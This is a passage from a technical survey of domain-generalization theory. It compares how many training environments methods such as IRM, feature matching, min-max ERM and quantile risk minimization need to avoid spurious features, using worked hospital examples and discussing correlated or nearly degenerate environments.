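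For 1,000 spurious features, ln d_s is about 7 and its square about 48, but the paper does not specify the constants that multiply these numbers. The lemma also applies only to groups smaller than some multiple of d_s, so for small problems there may be no group size that satisfies both conditions. The result is best read as a statement about growth. Going from a thousand spurious features to a million multiplies (ln d_s)² by four and the linear threshold by a thousand.

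### IRM and ERM do not benefit

The same random covariances do little to reduce the number of environments IRM needs. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever E ≤ d_s and the means are linearly independent, some non-zero combination u of the spurious features has a mean u·μ_e equal to its variance uᵀΣ_e u in every environment. This combination satisfies IRM's constraint because its ratio of mean to variance is always one.

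The proof is geometric. For each environment e, the equation uᵀΣ_e u = u·μ_e describes an ellipsoid that passes through the origin. With two spurious features, the ellipsoids are ellipses, and two ellipses that cross at the origin must cross again, because a closed curve that enters another must also leave it. A theorem from topology extends this to d_s ellipsoids in d_s dimensions. In a two-feature example, suppose the features have means (1, 0) and variances (1, 3) in the first environment, means (0, 1) and variances (1/3, 1) in the second, and no covariance in either. The ellipses cross again at u = (3/4, 1/4), where the combination's mean and variance both equal 3/4 in the first environment and 1/4 in the second.

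This holds for all positive definite covariance matrices, so randomness in G_e cannot prevent it. For a single combination of features, IRM checks one ratio per environment, while feature matching compares whole covariance matrices. Only comparisons of whole covariance matrices can exploit dense random shifts, so methods based on means don't benefit from them either.

For ERM, the theorem is more conditional. It considers spurious covariances with M_e = σ_s² I and invariant covariance σ_c² I. If a linear predictor's accuracy reaches

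Φ(2|μ_c| / min(σ_c, σ_s))

in every training environment, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, it is wrong at least half the time in every environment with reversed correlations. The reason is that the invariant features can supply at most half of such a strong signal, and reversing the rest outweighs them. In the two-feature example from the start, the threshold is 97.7%, and ERM exceeded it.

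The theorem assumes E ≤ d_s, but its proof never uses this assumption. The number of environments matters only indirectly, because high accuracy in every environment is easier to achieve when there are few of them. The first version of the paper stated that ERM and IRM "cannot generalize" with so few environments, which the published version changed to the more accurate "can fail".

### Two environments are enough for the same model

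An appendix to the paper describes a method that needs only two environments under the same assumption. Chen and colleagues subtract the covariance matrices of the positive examples in the two environments, which leaves only the spurious part, B(Σ_1 − Σ_2)Bᵀ. With probability one, Σ_1 − Σ_2 has full rank, so the columns of this matrix span every spurious direction. The method then projects the inputs onto the orthogonal complement of their span and computes the best linear classifier there, which is the optimal invariant predictor.

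So the logarithm comes from the iterative algorithm, not the problem. The two-environment method needs only a difference of full rank, not noise of a particular size. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they wanted to explain why feature-matching methods work, not to solve one model as efficiently as possible. They also call the two-environment method "extremely brittle", and the published version gives the method's reliance on Gaussian data as an example.

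That particular criticism is only partly right. Subtracting covariances works for data of any shape, provided that the invariant features keep the same covariance and are uncorrelated with the spurious ones given the label. Only the optimality of the final classifier depends on Gaussian data. Two other weaknesses seem more serious:

- If two hospitals differ in only three of a thousand spurious directions, the difference has rank three and the method misses the other 997.
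- The method must tell eigenvalues that are exactly zero from eigenvalues that are not, and with real data none are exactly zero. With 500 positive examples per hospital, for instance, the estimate of a variance of 32 has a standard error of about 2. Small genuine differences disappear in this error, and small changes in the invariant features look like genuine differences.

Iterative matching has similar problems, since it also assumes dense shifts and an invariant covariance that doesn't change. But it combines several environments in each round, while the subtraction relies on a single pair.

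Wang and colleagues independently developed a nearly identical two-environment procedure. They warn that it becomes unreliable when the two environments have similar variances, and their practical version averages the subspaces from many pairs of environments. In simulations with five invariant and five spurious features and 10,000 examples per environment, it matched the ideal predictor with two or more environments, as long as the spurious variances differed.

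They also tried it on real images and text by applying it to the features of a trained network and refitting the last layer. On Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the background is misleading, accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 62.9% to 82.5%. On CelebA, where the task is hair colour and gender is the spurious attribute, it rose from 46.4% to 79.7%, although average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 90.1%. The gain on Waterbirds was much smaller with features from CLIP, a large pretrained model (from 53.0% to 55.8%). It almost vanished when the network had already been trained with GroupDRO, which minimizes the error of the worst group (from 90.8% to 91.0%).

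These results suggest that the method is less fragile than Chen and colleagues feared. However, Wang and colleagues defined the environments by the spurious attribute, with water backgrounds in one and land backgrounds in the other. We can't expect two hospitals to differ in exactly the feature that matters.

### The experiments with iterative matching

Chen and colleagues tested their algorithm on two kinds of data. The first was Gaussian, with three invariant features, 32 spurious features and 1,000 examples per environment. They drew the spurious means from a normal distribution with variance 10 and set each covariance matrix to G_e G_eᵀ, so M_e was zero. They trained on 3 to 15 environments, well below the 33 that methods based on means would need. Iterative matching had the highest test accuracy for the same number of environments. CORAL, an older feature-matching method, came next and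 also needed far fewer environments than ERM and IRM. CORAL trains the classifier while matching the features, and it doesn't require a proper projection, so it can reduce the mismatch by shrinking the features.

The second dataset, Noised MNIST, consists of handwritten digits with an extra row of 28 noisy pixels. Each digit has its own average noise pattern, which is the same in all 12 training environments, while the covariance of the noise changes between environments. In the test environments, the noise pattern belongs to a randomly chosen digit. Because the means never change in training, only the covariances show that the extra row is spurious.

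The original algorithm doesn't suit neural networks because its matching stage ignores the labels and may keep features that are useless for recognising digits. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted CORAL to match features at every layer, using either all environments at every layer or a different group of environments at each layer. The table shows the test accuracy for three network shapes.

| Method | One layer (24 units) | Three narrowing layers (128, 50, 24) | Three equal layers (24, 24, 24) |
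|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.6% | 56.0% | 62.1% |
| IRM | 59.0% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| CORAL, last layer only | 69.1% | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| CORAL, separate group per layer | 69.1% | 75.5% | 70.6% |
| CORAL, all environments at every layer | 69.1% | 77.9% | 70.4% |

Matching at several layers helped most when the layers became narrower, as in the theory, where each round leaves fewer dimensions. Using fresh groups of environments gave no advantage, although the proof requires them. In the narrowing network, reusing all the environments at every layer worked slightly better. Even the best result is far below the 95% or higher accuracy that small networks routinely achieve on ordinary MNIST digits.

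The covariances in both datasets come from the distribution that the theorem assumes, with dense, independent noise in every spurious direction. The experiments therefore test whether the algorithm works when the assumption holds, not how often it holds. Even this test is weakened because the researchers chose every method's settings by its accuracy on the test environments, which a real learner couldn't do, and because they generated each dataset only once. They repeated only the training, so the reported error bars don't include variation between draws of the environments.

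### Gradual improvement below the threshold

All these guarantees require a fixed minimum number of environments. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) looked for a guarantee that improves with every new environment.

They began with an experiment on standard image benchmarks, whose environments are styles such as photographs and sketches. They trained a network with ERM, froze its features, and refitted only the last linear layer with the help of data from the test environment. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than that of the best existing methods, and usually close to that of a whole network trained with the same data. ERM had apparently learned good enough features but combined them badly. If so, theories about linear predictors are more relevant to neural networks than they might seem.

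In this model, the label depends on a set of underlying features in the same way everywhere, but each environment has its own average b_e for these features and applies its own linear transformation to them before they are observed. The method first rescales the observed features in each environment so that their covariance matrix is the identity. It then fits one linear predictor to all environments, constrained so that the averages b_e do not affect its predictions. The solution is the true coefficient vector minus its component in the span of the averages. Unlike IRM and feature matching, the method can therefore keep a feature whose variance changes between environments.

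The guarantee rests on three main assumptions about the environments:

- The averages b_e are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ_b.
- The transformations may stretch the underlying features by different amounts, but only along axes that all environments share. Each environment may then rotate the result in its own way.
- Some directions are invariant, and Σ_b covers all the others.

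Once the number of environments reaches the rank of Σ_b, the method finds the best worst-case predictor with probability one. This is one environment fewer than d_s + 1, because the constraint applies to the averages themselves and not to their differences. Below that number, the excess error is at most a constant times

(λ₁/ξ) · √(r/E),

plus a term for the confidence level. Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ_b and ξ is the smallest gap between consecutive eigenvalues. The effective rank r is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by λ₁, and the bound requires E to be at least r. If ten directions have variance 1 and 990 have variance 0.001, the rank is 1,000 but the effective rank is only about 11.

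The bound shrinks like 1/√E, but it is too weak to establish any improvement. If two eigenvalues are equal, ξ is zero and the bound is infinite. This happens whenever there are two or more invariant directions, because they all have eigenvalue zero. Even if all d eigenvalues differ, the gaps between them add up to at most λ₁, so λ₁/ξ is at least d − 1. Since E is less than d in this range, √(r/E) is greater than 1/√d. The bound is therefore at least of order √d, but the projection error from which Rosenfeld and colleagues derive it cannot exceed 1.

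The improvement is real, at least in simple cases. If all d_s directions vary equally, E environments span a random E-dimensional subspace, and on average a fraction 1 − E/d_s of the predictor's squared weight on those directions remains. With 1,000 directions, 100 environments leave 90% and 900 leave 10%. The reduction is gradual but not logarithmic, because the constraint uses only means.

The benchmarks have three to five training environments. On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, the method beat ERM with the same frozen features by about three percentage points in every environment. On the larger DomainNet, it beat ERM in all six environments, by between 0.5 and 4.1 points. Results were mixed on VLCS, which combines four photo collections, and in one environment the method did 3.6 points worse than ERM. Chen and colleagues consider the differences in style on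 such benchmarks likely to be high-dimensional. If the spurious variation has hundreds of dimensions, the exact guarantee can't explain the gains with so few environments.

A more plausible explanation is that a few directions account for most of the variation. In the example with ten strongly varying directions and 990 weak ones, suppose the unconstrained predictor has all its spurious weight on the ten. After twenty environments, the variance that a new environment's average adds to the predictions falls to one or two per cent of its original value. This assumes that the new environment comes from the same Gaussian distribution. An environment that moves far along one of the 990 weak directions can still harm the predictions much more.

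## Training and test environments drawn from one population

The last example used randomness both to reveal the strong directions during training and to make a new environment unlikely to move far along the weak ones. Most theorems need randomness for only one of these purposes. Chen and colleagues add noise to the spurious covariances, which lets the learner find every spurious direction. The test environment may then be anything, including a hospital with all its correlations reversed. The theorems in this section instead treat training and test environments as independent draws from one population. The learner doesn't have to find any spurious direction, but the guarantee covers only new draws from that population.

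### From an average to most environments

This assumption is older than IRM. *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) gave the first formal treatment of domain generalization. The longer version, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), traces the two-stage sampling (first an environment, then examples from it) to work by Baxter in 1997 and 2000. Their main application is flow cytometry, which measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample. A pathologist must separate the relevant cells, such as lymphocytes, from the rest. The measurements vary from patient to patient, so each patient is an environment and each cell an example. The learner also sees the new patient's unlabelled cells, and its score is the error averaged over new patients.

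Dwork and colleagues point out that a predictor with an average error of 25% across environments could make no mistakes in three quarters of them and be wrong every time in the rest. They therefore ask for a predictor that does reasonably well in almost every environment.

The setup has a class of candidate predictors, a population of environments and an error threshold τ. A predictor fails in an environment if its error there exceeds τ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments, the learner must return a predictor that fails in at most a fraction γ of the population. The only substantial assumption is that some predictor in the class has error at most τ − α in every environment, where α is a safety margin.

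This assumption doesn't require an invariant feature or any particular relation among the environments, and a predictor that relies on spurious features can satisfy it. In the earlier example with one invariant and one spurious feature, a predictor using only the invariant feature is right 84.1% of the time. If the spurious mean lies between 1 and 3 in every hospital of the population, a predictor that weights the invariant and spurious features 1 to 2 is right at least 91.0% of the time in every hospital, so excluding the spurious feature would only lower accuracy in this population.

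Pooling the data can still select a predictor that does badly in some environments. Dwork and colleagues compare two predictors, one with an error of 30% in every environment and the other with no error in half of the environments and 50% in the other half. ERM picks the second because its average error is lower, at 25%. They instead use min-max ERM, which picks the predictor with the lowest maximum error across the training environments. It picks the first predictor unless all E training environments come from the half where the second has no error, which has probability 2^(−E).

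### The domain shattering dimension

The number of environments the learner needs depends on how freely the predictors' successes and failures can vary across environments. Dwork and colleagues measure this with the domain shattering dimension. A set of environments is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two parts (either may be empty), some predictor in the class has error below τ − α in every environment in the first part and above τ in every environment in the second. The dimension, k, is the size of the largest shattered set.

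For example, suppose there are only two kinds of hospital. In the usual kind, a certain scanner goes with pneumonia, and in the reversed kind it goes with health. The labels are balanced, and the class has four predictors:

| Predictor | Error in usual hospitals | Error in reversed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Lung pattern | 20% | 20% |
| Scanner | 5% | 95% |
| Opposite of scanner | 95% | 5% |
| Always "pneumonia" | 50% | 50% |

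With τ = 30% and α = 5%, an error below 25% counts as a success and one above 30% as a failure. One usual and one reversed hospital form a shattered set, because all four combinations of success and failure appear in the table. Any third hospital would be the same kind as one of these two, and no predictor can succeed in one hospital and fail in another of the same kind, so k = 2. k would still be 2 with more predictors, or with a scanner that leaves traces in a thousand pixels instead of one.

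The same reasoning applies when hospitals are merely similar. Suppose every environment resembles at least one of M reference environments, meaning that any predictor with error at most τ in either environment has errors in the two that differ by at most α/2. Dwork and colleagues prove that k is then at most M.

### How many environments are enough

Dwork and colleagues prove that the predictor chosen by min-max ERM fails in at most a fraction of order

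(k ln² E + ln(1/δ)) / E

of the population, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the learner estimates each error only to within ε, the assumed good predictor must have error at most τ − α − 2ε.

The proof uses independence in much the same way as the logarithmic counts did. Because a good predictor exists, the chosen one succeeds in every training environment. With M predictors in the class, the union bound gives at most M(1 − γ)^E for the chance that any of them succeeds in all E training environments but fails in more than a fraction γ of the population. For γ = δ = 0.05, keeping this bound at or below δ requires 86 environments for four predictors, 194 for a thousand and 328 for a million.

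For an infinite class, the proof also uses a hypothetical second set of E random environments. The predictors of concern are those that never fail in the first set but often fail in the second. Only their patterns of successes and failures on the 2E environments matter, so the union bound is over patterns instead of predictors. The number of patterns is at most 2E raised to a power of order k ln(2E). The exponent has the extra logarithm because errors between τ − α and τ count as neither success nor failure.

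The bound is close to the best possible. To show this, Dwork and colleagues construct a population in which one very easy environment has probability 1 − 4γ and k rare environments share the remaining 4γ. Each rare environment has two possible versions, and a predictor that does well in one does badly in the other, because the second version contains examples from the first with their labels reversed. A learner that hasn't seen a rare environment can only guess which version is in the population. To keep the failures below γ, it must see about half of the rare environments, which takes at least k/(16γ) draws. For k = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, that is 1,250 environments. The result is limited because the constructed environments may not belong to the original family and the error threshold in the lower bound is somewhat stricter than τ.

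### The connection to VC dimension

The domain shattering dimension is hard to compute, but the more familiar VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension limits it. The VC dimension v of a class is the largest number of examples that its predictors can label in every possible way. Lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is three. For linear predictors with d inputs and an intercept, the VC dimension is d + 1. In ordinary learning from a single source, v determines how many examples a learner needs.

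Dwork and colleagues prove that k is at most of order v log(1/α), whatever the environments are. If a class shatters k environments, it must contain 2^k predictors, any two of which differ in error by more than α in at least one environment. A sample of order k/α² examples from each environment is enough to estimate all these errors to within α/2, so any two predictors must label at least one sampled example differently. But a class of VC dimension v can label n examples in at most about (en/v)^v ways. Here n is of order k²/α², and the number of ways must be at least 2^k, which gives the bound.

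Some classes reach this bound up to a constant factor, so k could be unlimited without a margin, even for v = 1. A fixed margin ensures that any class learnable from one source is also learnable across a population of environments.

The number of environments needed falls only when the environments resemble one another in ways relevant to the predictors. Drawing them from one population does not by itself make that number logarithmic. For linear predictors with a thousand inputs, the general bound on k is of order 1,000 · log(1/α), and the number of environments is larger by a factor of about 1/γ. That can exceed the d_s + 1 environments that IRM needs, even though the guarantee is weaker.

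### Choosing the fraction first

Dwork and colleagues fix the acceptable error and bound the fraction of environments that exceed it. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, fix the fraction and look for the lowest error. If R_e(f) is the expected loss of predictor f in environment e, quantile risk minimization solves

minimize t over f and t, subject to: R_e(f) ≤ t with probability at least 1 − γ over environments e.

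Setting γ = 0.5 minimizes the median loss over environments, while γ = 0 gives the worst case within the population.

With few training environments, the learner has little information about the upper end of the loss distribution. Eastwood and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the training losses that extends beyond the largest one. As γ approaches zero, the method increasingly penalizes differences in loss between environments, and under further conditions it recovers the predictor based on the causes of the label.

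Eastwood and colleagues tested their method on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from 243 camera traps for training and 48 for testing. With ERM, 90% of the test cameras had a loss below 2.73. With the new method at γ = 0.1, 90% had a loss below 1.81. The average loss also fell, from 1.31 to 0.98, which is surprising because the method doesn't aim to reduce the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few for a fair comparison, or that the test cameras are harder than a random draw would be.

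On Colored MNIST, the method reached 71.4% in the test environment with the reversed correlation, compared with 27.9% for ERM and 72.1% for a network trained on grey digits. It succeeded because it equalized the losses in the two training environments, and only a predictor that ignores colour has equal losses in both. The population assumption can't explain this success, because the two training environments give almost no information about how often a reversed one occurs in the population.

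### Is there a population, and did anyone sample from it?

The theorem of Dwork and colleagues holds for any distribution over environments. So does a more recent bound in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025), which studies predictors that can return several labels at once. The learner doesn't need to know the distribution, but one has to exist. For example, drawing at random from a list of all hospitals in a country defines a distribution. The list doesn't include hospitals that will open next year, or existing hospitals as they will be after they replace their scanners.

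Sampling environments independently is the harder requirement to meet. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that independent draws are rare in practice, because hospitals share funders and service providers. They propose choosing 100 US hospitals at random, labelling data from each, and deploying the trained system in all US hospitals. The NIH and Mount Sinai were not chosen this way for the pneumonia study. Dwork and colleagues want to transfer knowledge from well-funded research hospitals to remote communities, which doesn't fit the assumption either. If the training data come only from research hospitals, the theorem covers other research hospitals but not remote communities.

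A milder bias weakens the guarantee by a known factor. If each kind of hospital is at most c times as common among the hospitals using the system as in the training population, the system fails in at most a fraction cγ of the hospitals using it. With c = 10 and γ = 0.05, it could fail in up to half of them. If rural hospitals use the system but never appear in the training population, no finite c exists.

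*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) shows that the total number of labelled examples need not grow with the number of hospitals in the training data. Its method allows the predictor to do badly in a small share of the training environments, which increases γ by that share. The number of hospitals must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, but each hospital can supply fewer patients.

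Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, relax the sampling requirement. All environments still come from one distribution, but the training environments may be correlated with one another as long as the test environments are independent of them. They consider this condition trivially satisfied in practice. However, it allows a hundred training environments that are copies of a single draw. Their bound is then not automatically tighter than with one environment, because it depends on how strongly, on average, the learned predictor depends on each training environment.

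### Is the test environment another draw?

The guarantee applies to a hospital chosen at random, after training, from the same population as the training hospitals. A hospital that asks for the system may differ from a random one. For example, its existing tools may work poorly because its patients are unusual. Benchmarks such as iWildCam and Colored MNIST also depart from random choice. An adversary who picks the test environment needs only one where the system fails, however unlikely that environment is to be drawn at random.

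### The rare hospital that reverses the correlation

Even if all the sampling is perfect, someone has to accept failure in a fraction γ of the environments. Suppose 95% of hospitals have a spurious mean of 2 and the remaining 5% have a spurious mean of −2, with the same invariant feature as before. The probability that E independent draws miss a kind of hospital with share γ is (1 − γ)^E:

| Share of reversed hospitals (γ) | E = 3 | E = 10 | E = 50 | E = 100 | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing one |
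|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 299 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 59 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 | 29 |

If 5% of hospitals are reversed, a training sample of ten hospitals contains no reversed ones 60% of the time. All the training environments then have the same distribution, so ERM and min-max ERM both find the predictor that is right only 9.0% of the time when the correlation is reversed. This predictor still meets the standard for τ = 20% and γ = 0.05, because it fails in exactly 5% of hospitals.

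If the training data include just one reversed hospital, min-max ERM drops the spurious feature, because any linear predictor that gives the feature weight, positive or negative, has an accuracy below 84.1% in one of the two kinds of hospital. ERM still relies on the feature if one of ten equally large training hospitals is reversed, since the average spurious mean is still 1.6.

Whether a 5% failure rate is tolerable depends partly on how many hospitals use the system. Among 100 new hospitals, five would be reversed on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.4%. The guarantee limits the number of failures but not their severity, and it weights large and small hospitals equally. But a failure this severe is easy to detect. A reversed hospital that tested the predictor on 20 of its own labelled patients would see about two correct answers, compared with about 17 from the invariant predictor.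 A population guarantee is much more useful when each new site can check the system before relying on it.

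## Correlated and nearly degenerate shifts

Hospitals in one chain may buy scanners from the same maker and follow the same imaging protocol, so their spurious correlations tend to be similar. These environments are not independent draws, but they can still be in general position. That is often enough to exclude every spurious feature when data is unlimited, but correlated environments can cause serious problems with realistic amounts of data.

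### Correlated draws are still in general position

The spurious means of E environments form the rows of a matrix with d_s columns. They fail to be in general position only if certain determinants formed from this matrix are zero. Each determinant is a polynomial in the matrix entries, and the zeros of a polynomial have no volume unless it is zero everywhere. So if the entries have a joint density, the means are in general position with probability one, whether or not the rows are independent.

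For example, let μ_e = √ρ·a + √(1−ρ)·b_e, where the vector a is shared by the whole chain, b_e is specific to hospital e, and all their coordinates are independent standard normal draws. The means of any two hospitals then have correlation ρ in every coordinate. Even if ρ is 0.99, d_s + 1 such means are in general position with probability one, and IRM excludes all the spurious features if their variances are equal. This fails at ρ = 1, when all the hospitals have the same mean.

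Iterative feature matching also works when the shifts are correlated, if the data are unlimited. Suppose m spurious dimensions remain. By the earlier count, matching three environments with a projection that keeps more than (m − 1)/2 of them imposes more equations than the projection has free parameters. The equations are independent and linear in the covariance matrices, so the set of matrices that allow any such match has zero volume. If the covariance matrices have a joint density, each new group of environments has a density conditional on the earlier groups, so the argument applies in every round. Nine rounds of three environments eliminate 1,000 spurious dimensions, however strong the correlation.

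Independence adds a bound on near matches. In the proof by Chen and colleagues, the probability that a fixed projection almost matches falls exponentially with the number of environments in the group. This need not hold for correlated noise. If the hospitals in the second group belong to the same chains as those in the first and have nearly the same covariances, a projection that matches the first group will almost match the second. Unlimited data would reveal the difference, but a few hundred patients per hospital might not. The theorem does allow correlation through the arbitrary matrices M_e, which can be the same in every environment as long as the added noise is independent.

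Correlation does more damage when hospitals can copy a decision exactly. Return to the learner that observes each feature separately and discards those that shift. Suppose that for each feature there is a 10% chance that head office makes one decision for all hospitals, and otherwise each hospital decides for itself. Either way, a decision leads to a shift half the time. The decisions of two hospitals then have a correlation of only 0.1, but a feature escapes notice in E hospitals with probability

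0.05 + 0.9 · 2^(−E).

Fifteen hospitals were enough for 1,000 features when the decisions were independent, but with correlated decisions about 50 features go undetected on average, no matter how many hospitals the learner has. The general-position argument doesn't help either, because the decisions are discrete and so have no density.

### The effective number of environments

Correlation always matters for averages. Let K environments each supply a number with variance v, such as the accuracy of a predictor at that hospital, and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

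(1/K²) · [Kv + K(K − 1)ρv] = v · (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K.

The average of n independent numbers has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of environments:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

For K = 50 and ρ = 0.3, the effective number of hospitals is about 3.2. Adding more hospitals of the same kind hardly helps, because for positive ρ the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. If accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over 50 hospitals has a standard error of 1.4 points when they are independent and 5.6 points when ρ = 0.3.

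Adding hospitals from new chains raises the effective number more than adding hospitals from the same chains. Five chains of ten hospitals, with correlation 0.6 within a chain and none between chains, amount to 7.8 independent hospitals. Adding hospitals to these five chains can never raise the effective number above 8.3, but 50 hospitals from 50 unrelated chains count as 50. Negative correlation raises the effective number above K. In the pair of opposite environments described earlier, ρ is −1 and the effective number is infinite because the two spurious means cancel exactly in the average.

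The effective number does not determine how many environments IRM needs for exact exclusion. Both quantities appear in the distance D from the origin to the affine hull of the means, which measures how much spurious signal survives IRM. Subtracting one hospital's mean from another's cancels the chain's vector a, so E correlated hospitals still reveal E − 1 spurious directions. D is the length of what remains of the average mean after removing those directions. In each of the d_s + 1 − E directions left over, the average mean has variance (1 + (E − 1)ρ)/E. The average of D² is therefore

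(d_s + 1 − E) · (1 + (E − 1)ρ) / E,

or d_s + 1 − E divided by the effective number of environments. The first factor reaches zero at d_s + 1 environments for any ρ below 1. The second never falls below ρ, so the gradual improvement before the threshold largely disappears. The table shows IRM's accuracy with the correlations reversed, using this average and the same setting as before (d_s = 1,000, unit variances and an invariant feature that is right 84.1% of the time).

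| Training environments (E) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 2.9% | below 0.1% |
| 900 | 80.0% | 46.7% | below 0.1% |
| 990 | 83.7% | 79.7% | 13.3% |
| 1,001 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect from a few hospitals, removes most of the benefit of having 500 environments instead of 100.

### Features that move together

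Correlation between features, which relates the columns of the matrix of means rather than its rows, causes a different problem from correlation between environments. Suppose a software package both adds a border to an image and raises its contrast, and the two features have means t_e and t_e − 1 in hospital e. Each mean varies from hospital to hospital, but the difference between the features always has mean 1, so it looks invariant and IRM does not remove it, even with a million independent hospitals.

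If the two means have variance 1 across hospitals and a correlation of 0.99 instead of 1, their difference varies with a standard deviation of 0.14. General position holds again, but the learner needs enough data to detect that small variation.

### When the exceptions are close

The measure-zero argument covers exact coincidences but says nothing about how often environments come close to one. Suppose all hospitals have nearly the same spurious mean,

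μ_e = m + δ·g_e,

where the vectors g_e are independent standard normal draws and δ is small. For any positive δ, the affine hull of d_s + 1 such means fills the whole space, so the spurious features fail to survive if the data are unlimited.

With n patients per hospital, each hospital's estimated mean along the direction of m has a standard error of σ/√n. The true means of two hospitals along m typically differ by √2·δ, and their estimated difference has a standard error of √2·σ/√n. The typical difference equals its standard error when n = σ²/δ², or 400 patients per hospital for σ = 1 and δ = 0.05. Telling the hospitals apart reliably takes far more patients, since the typical difference reaches three standard errors only at 3,600 per hospital. A test that pools many hospitals can detect some variation with fewer patients in each if the direction is known in advance, but a learner has to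 search all directions, and sampling error creates apparent variation in every one.

A learner that misses the variation can fail badly. If m has length 2, the combination of spurious features along m looks like an invariant feature with mean 2. A learner that adds this combination to the usual invariant feature fails as badly as ERM did in the first two-feature example.

Large independent shifts can also be nearly degenerate when there are barely enough environments. With δ = 1, d_s = 1,000 and 1,001 environments, standard results on Gaussian matrices imply that the means vary by only about 0.001 along the direction in which they vary least. A hospital would need about a million patients to get a standard error that small. With 4,000 environments, the smallest variation is about 0.5. The theoretical minimum of d_s + 1 environments is therefore a poor target when data are finite.

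### How common near-violations can be

The same problem arises in causal inference. Many algorithms that infer a causal graph test which variables are correlated, often after conditioning on others. Suppose X₁ affects X₃ directly with strength a, and also through X₂ with strengths b and c. With unit noise variances, the covariance of X₁ and X₃ is a + bc, which vanishes if a = −bc. An algorithm would then find no correlation between X₁ and X₃, even though X₁ causes X₃. The faithfulness assumption rules out such cancellations, and the usual defence is that the coefficients producing them form a surface with no volume.

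Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured the region around these surfaces. They counted a near-violation whenever a correlation or partial correlation that should be non-zero was at most λ in absolute value. Existing guarantees for the algorithms require λ to be of order 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so λ = 0.01 corresponds to roughly 10,000 observations and λ = 0.001 to a million. In simulated graphs with ten variables, about two neighbours per variable and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, nearly every graph had a near-violation at λ = 0.1, as did about 90% at λ = 0.01 and 70% at λ = 0.001.

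The frequency of near-violations depends heavily on the shape of the graph. For a tree with p variables, Uhler and colleagues prove that near-violations fill at least a fraction 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1) of the space of coefficients. With λ = 0.01, this lower bound is 8.6% for ten variables and 63% for a hundred. If ten variables instead form a graph in which two of them are connected through each of the other eight, the lower bound exceeds 99.9%. Excluding weak effects made near-violations much rarer in trees but barely changed their frequency in the second kind of graph, because strong effects along different paths can also cancel.

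These results show that a set with no volume can pass close to almost every point in a space. The percentages do not carry over to domain generalization. Ten variables allow 11,520 combinations of a pair and a conditioning set, and one small correlation among those that should be non-zero is enough for a near-violation. Adding variables to a graph creates more opportunities for cancellation. In domain generalization, a set of d_s + 1 means is in general position unless a single determinant is zero, and near-coincidences become rarer as independent environments are added beyond the threshold.

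The uniform distribution of coefficients is also a choice. Uhler and colleagues note that near-violations would be more common if coefficients clustered around zero and less common if they lay near −1 and 1. Similarly, how close the hospital environments come to a coincidence depends on the density they are drawn from, and theorems that assume only general position do not specify that density.

### Two kinds of diversity and a margin

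Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, splits the usual requirement that environments be "sufficiently diverse" into two parts. In a causal graph with a target Y, a set of variables is invariant if the distribution of Y given those variables is the same in every environment. Y's parents (its direct causes) serve as the invariant features, and its descendants (the variables it affects directly or indirectly) serve as the spurious ones.

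The first condition is that any set containing a descendant of Y must fail the invariance test in some pair of environments. If no environment disturbs the path from Y to a descendant, a set that includes that descendant may pass, and the predictor then relies on a spurious feature. The second condition is that any set missing a parent of Y must also fail. If a parent never shifts, a set without it may pass. The resulting predictor is less accurate than it could be and may break down at a new hospital where that parent does shift.

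If both conditions hold, and no environment changes how Y depends on its parents, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every parent of Y and none of its descendants. These sets may also include variables that are neither parents nor descendants, so more than one set can be invariant.

Shifting every parent does not guarantee the second condition. If Y depends on its parents through a function that levels off, a large shift in one parent can push the function into its flat part, where changes in the others no longer affect Y. Patel tested a method that keeps only the variables common to all accepted sets. Its average overlap with the true parents (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.41 when the second condition held, 0.15 when it held weakly and 0.03 when it failed. In the last case the method returned almost nothing, which is safer than returning the wrong variables. The experiments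 do not show the more dangerous failure of the first condition, because every altered environment disturbed the direct effects of Y.

With finite data, Patel also needs every non-invariant set under consideration to differ from invariance by at least a fixed margin. Patel measures this difference as the sum of squared distances between each environment's conditional distribution and the average across environments, so it grows roughly as δ² when shifts of size δ are small. The margin must exceed a multiple of the squared estimation error, which falls with sample size n as n^(−2b) for some b of at most 1/2. The required sample size therefore grows as δ^(−1/b) as δ shrinks. At best this is 1/δ², as in the example with nearly equal means, but for b = 1/4 it is 1/δ⁴.

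In a simulation with 1,000 candidate variables, four parents and five environments, Patel's method found the exact set of parents in none of eight runs with 250 samples and in three of eight with 2,000, although the environments were equally diverse in both cases. With too little data, the test accepted sets that were not invariant, and one such mistake can determine the answer. Having to make many decisions makes this worse. In a smaller simulation with eight variables and 500 samples, each type of decision was right at least 92% of the time, but all the decisions needed to recover the parents were right in only three of eight runs.

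### A coincidence blurred by noise

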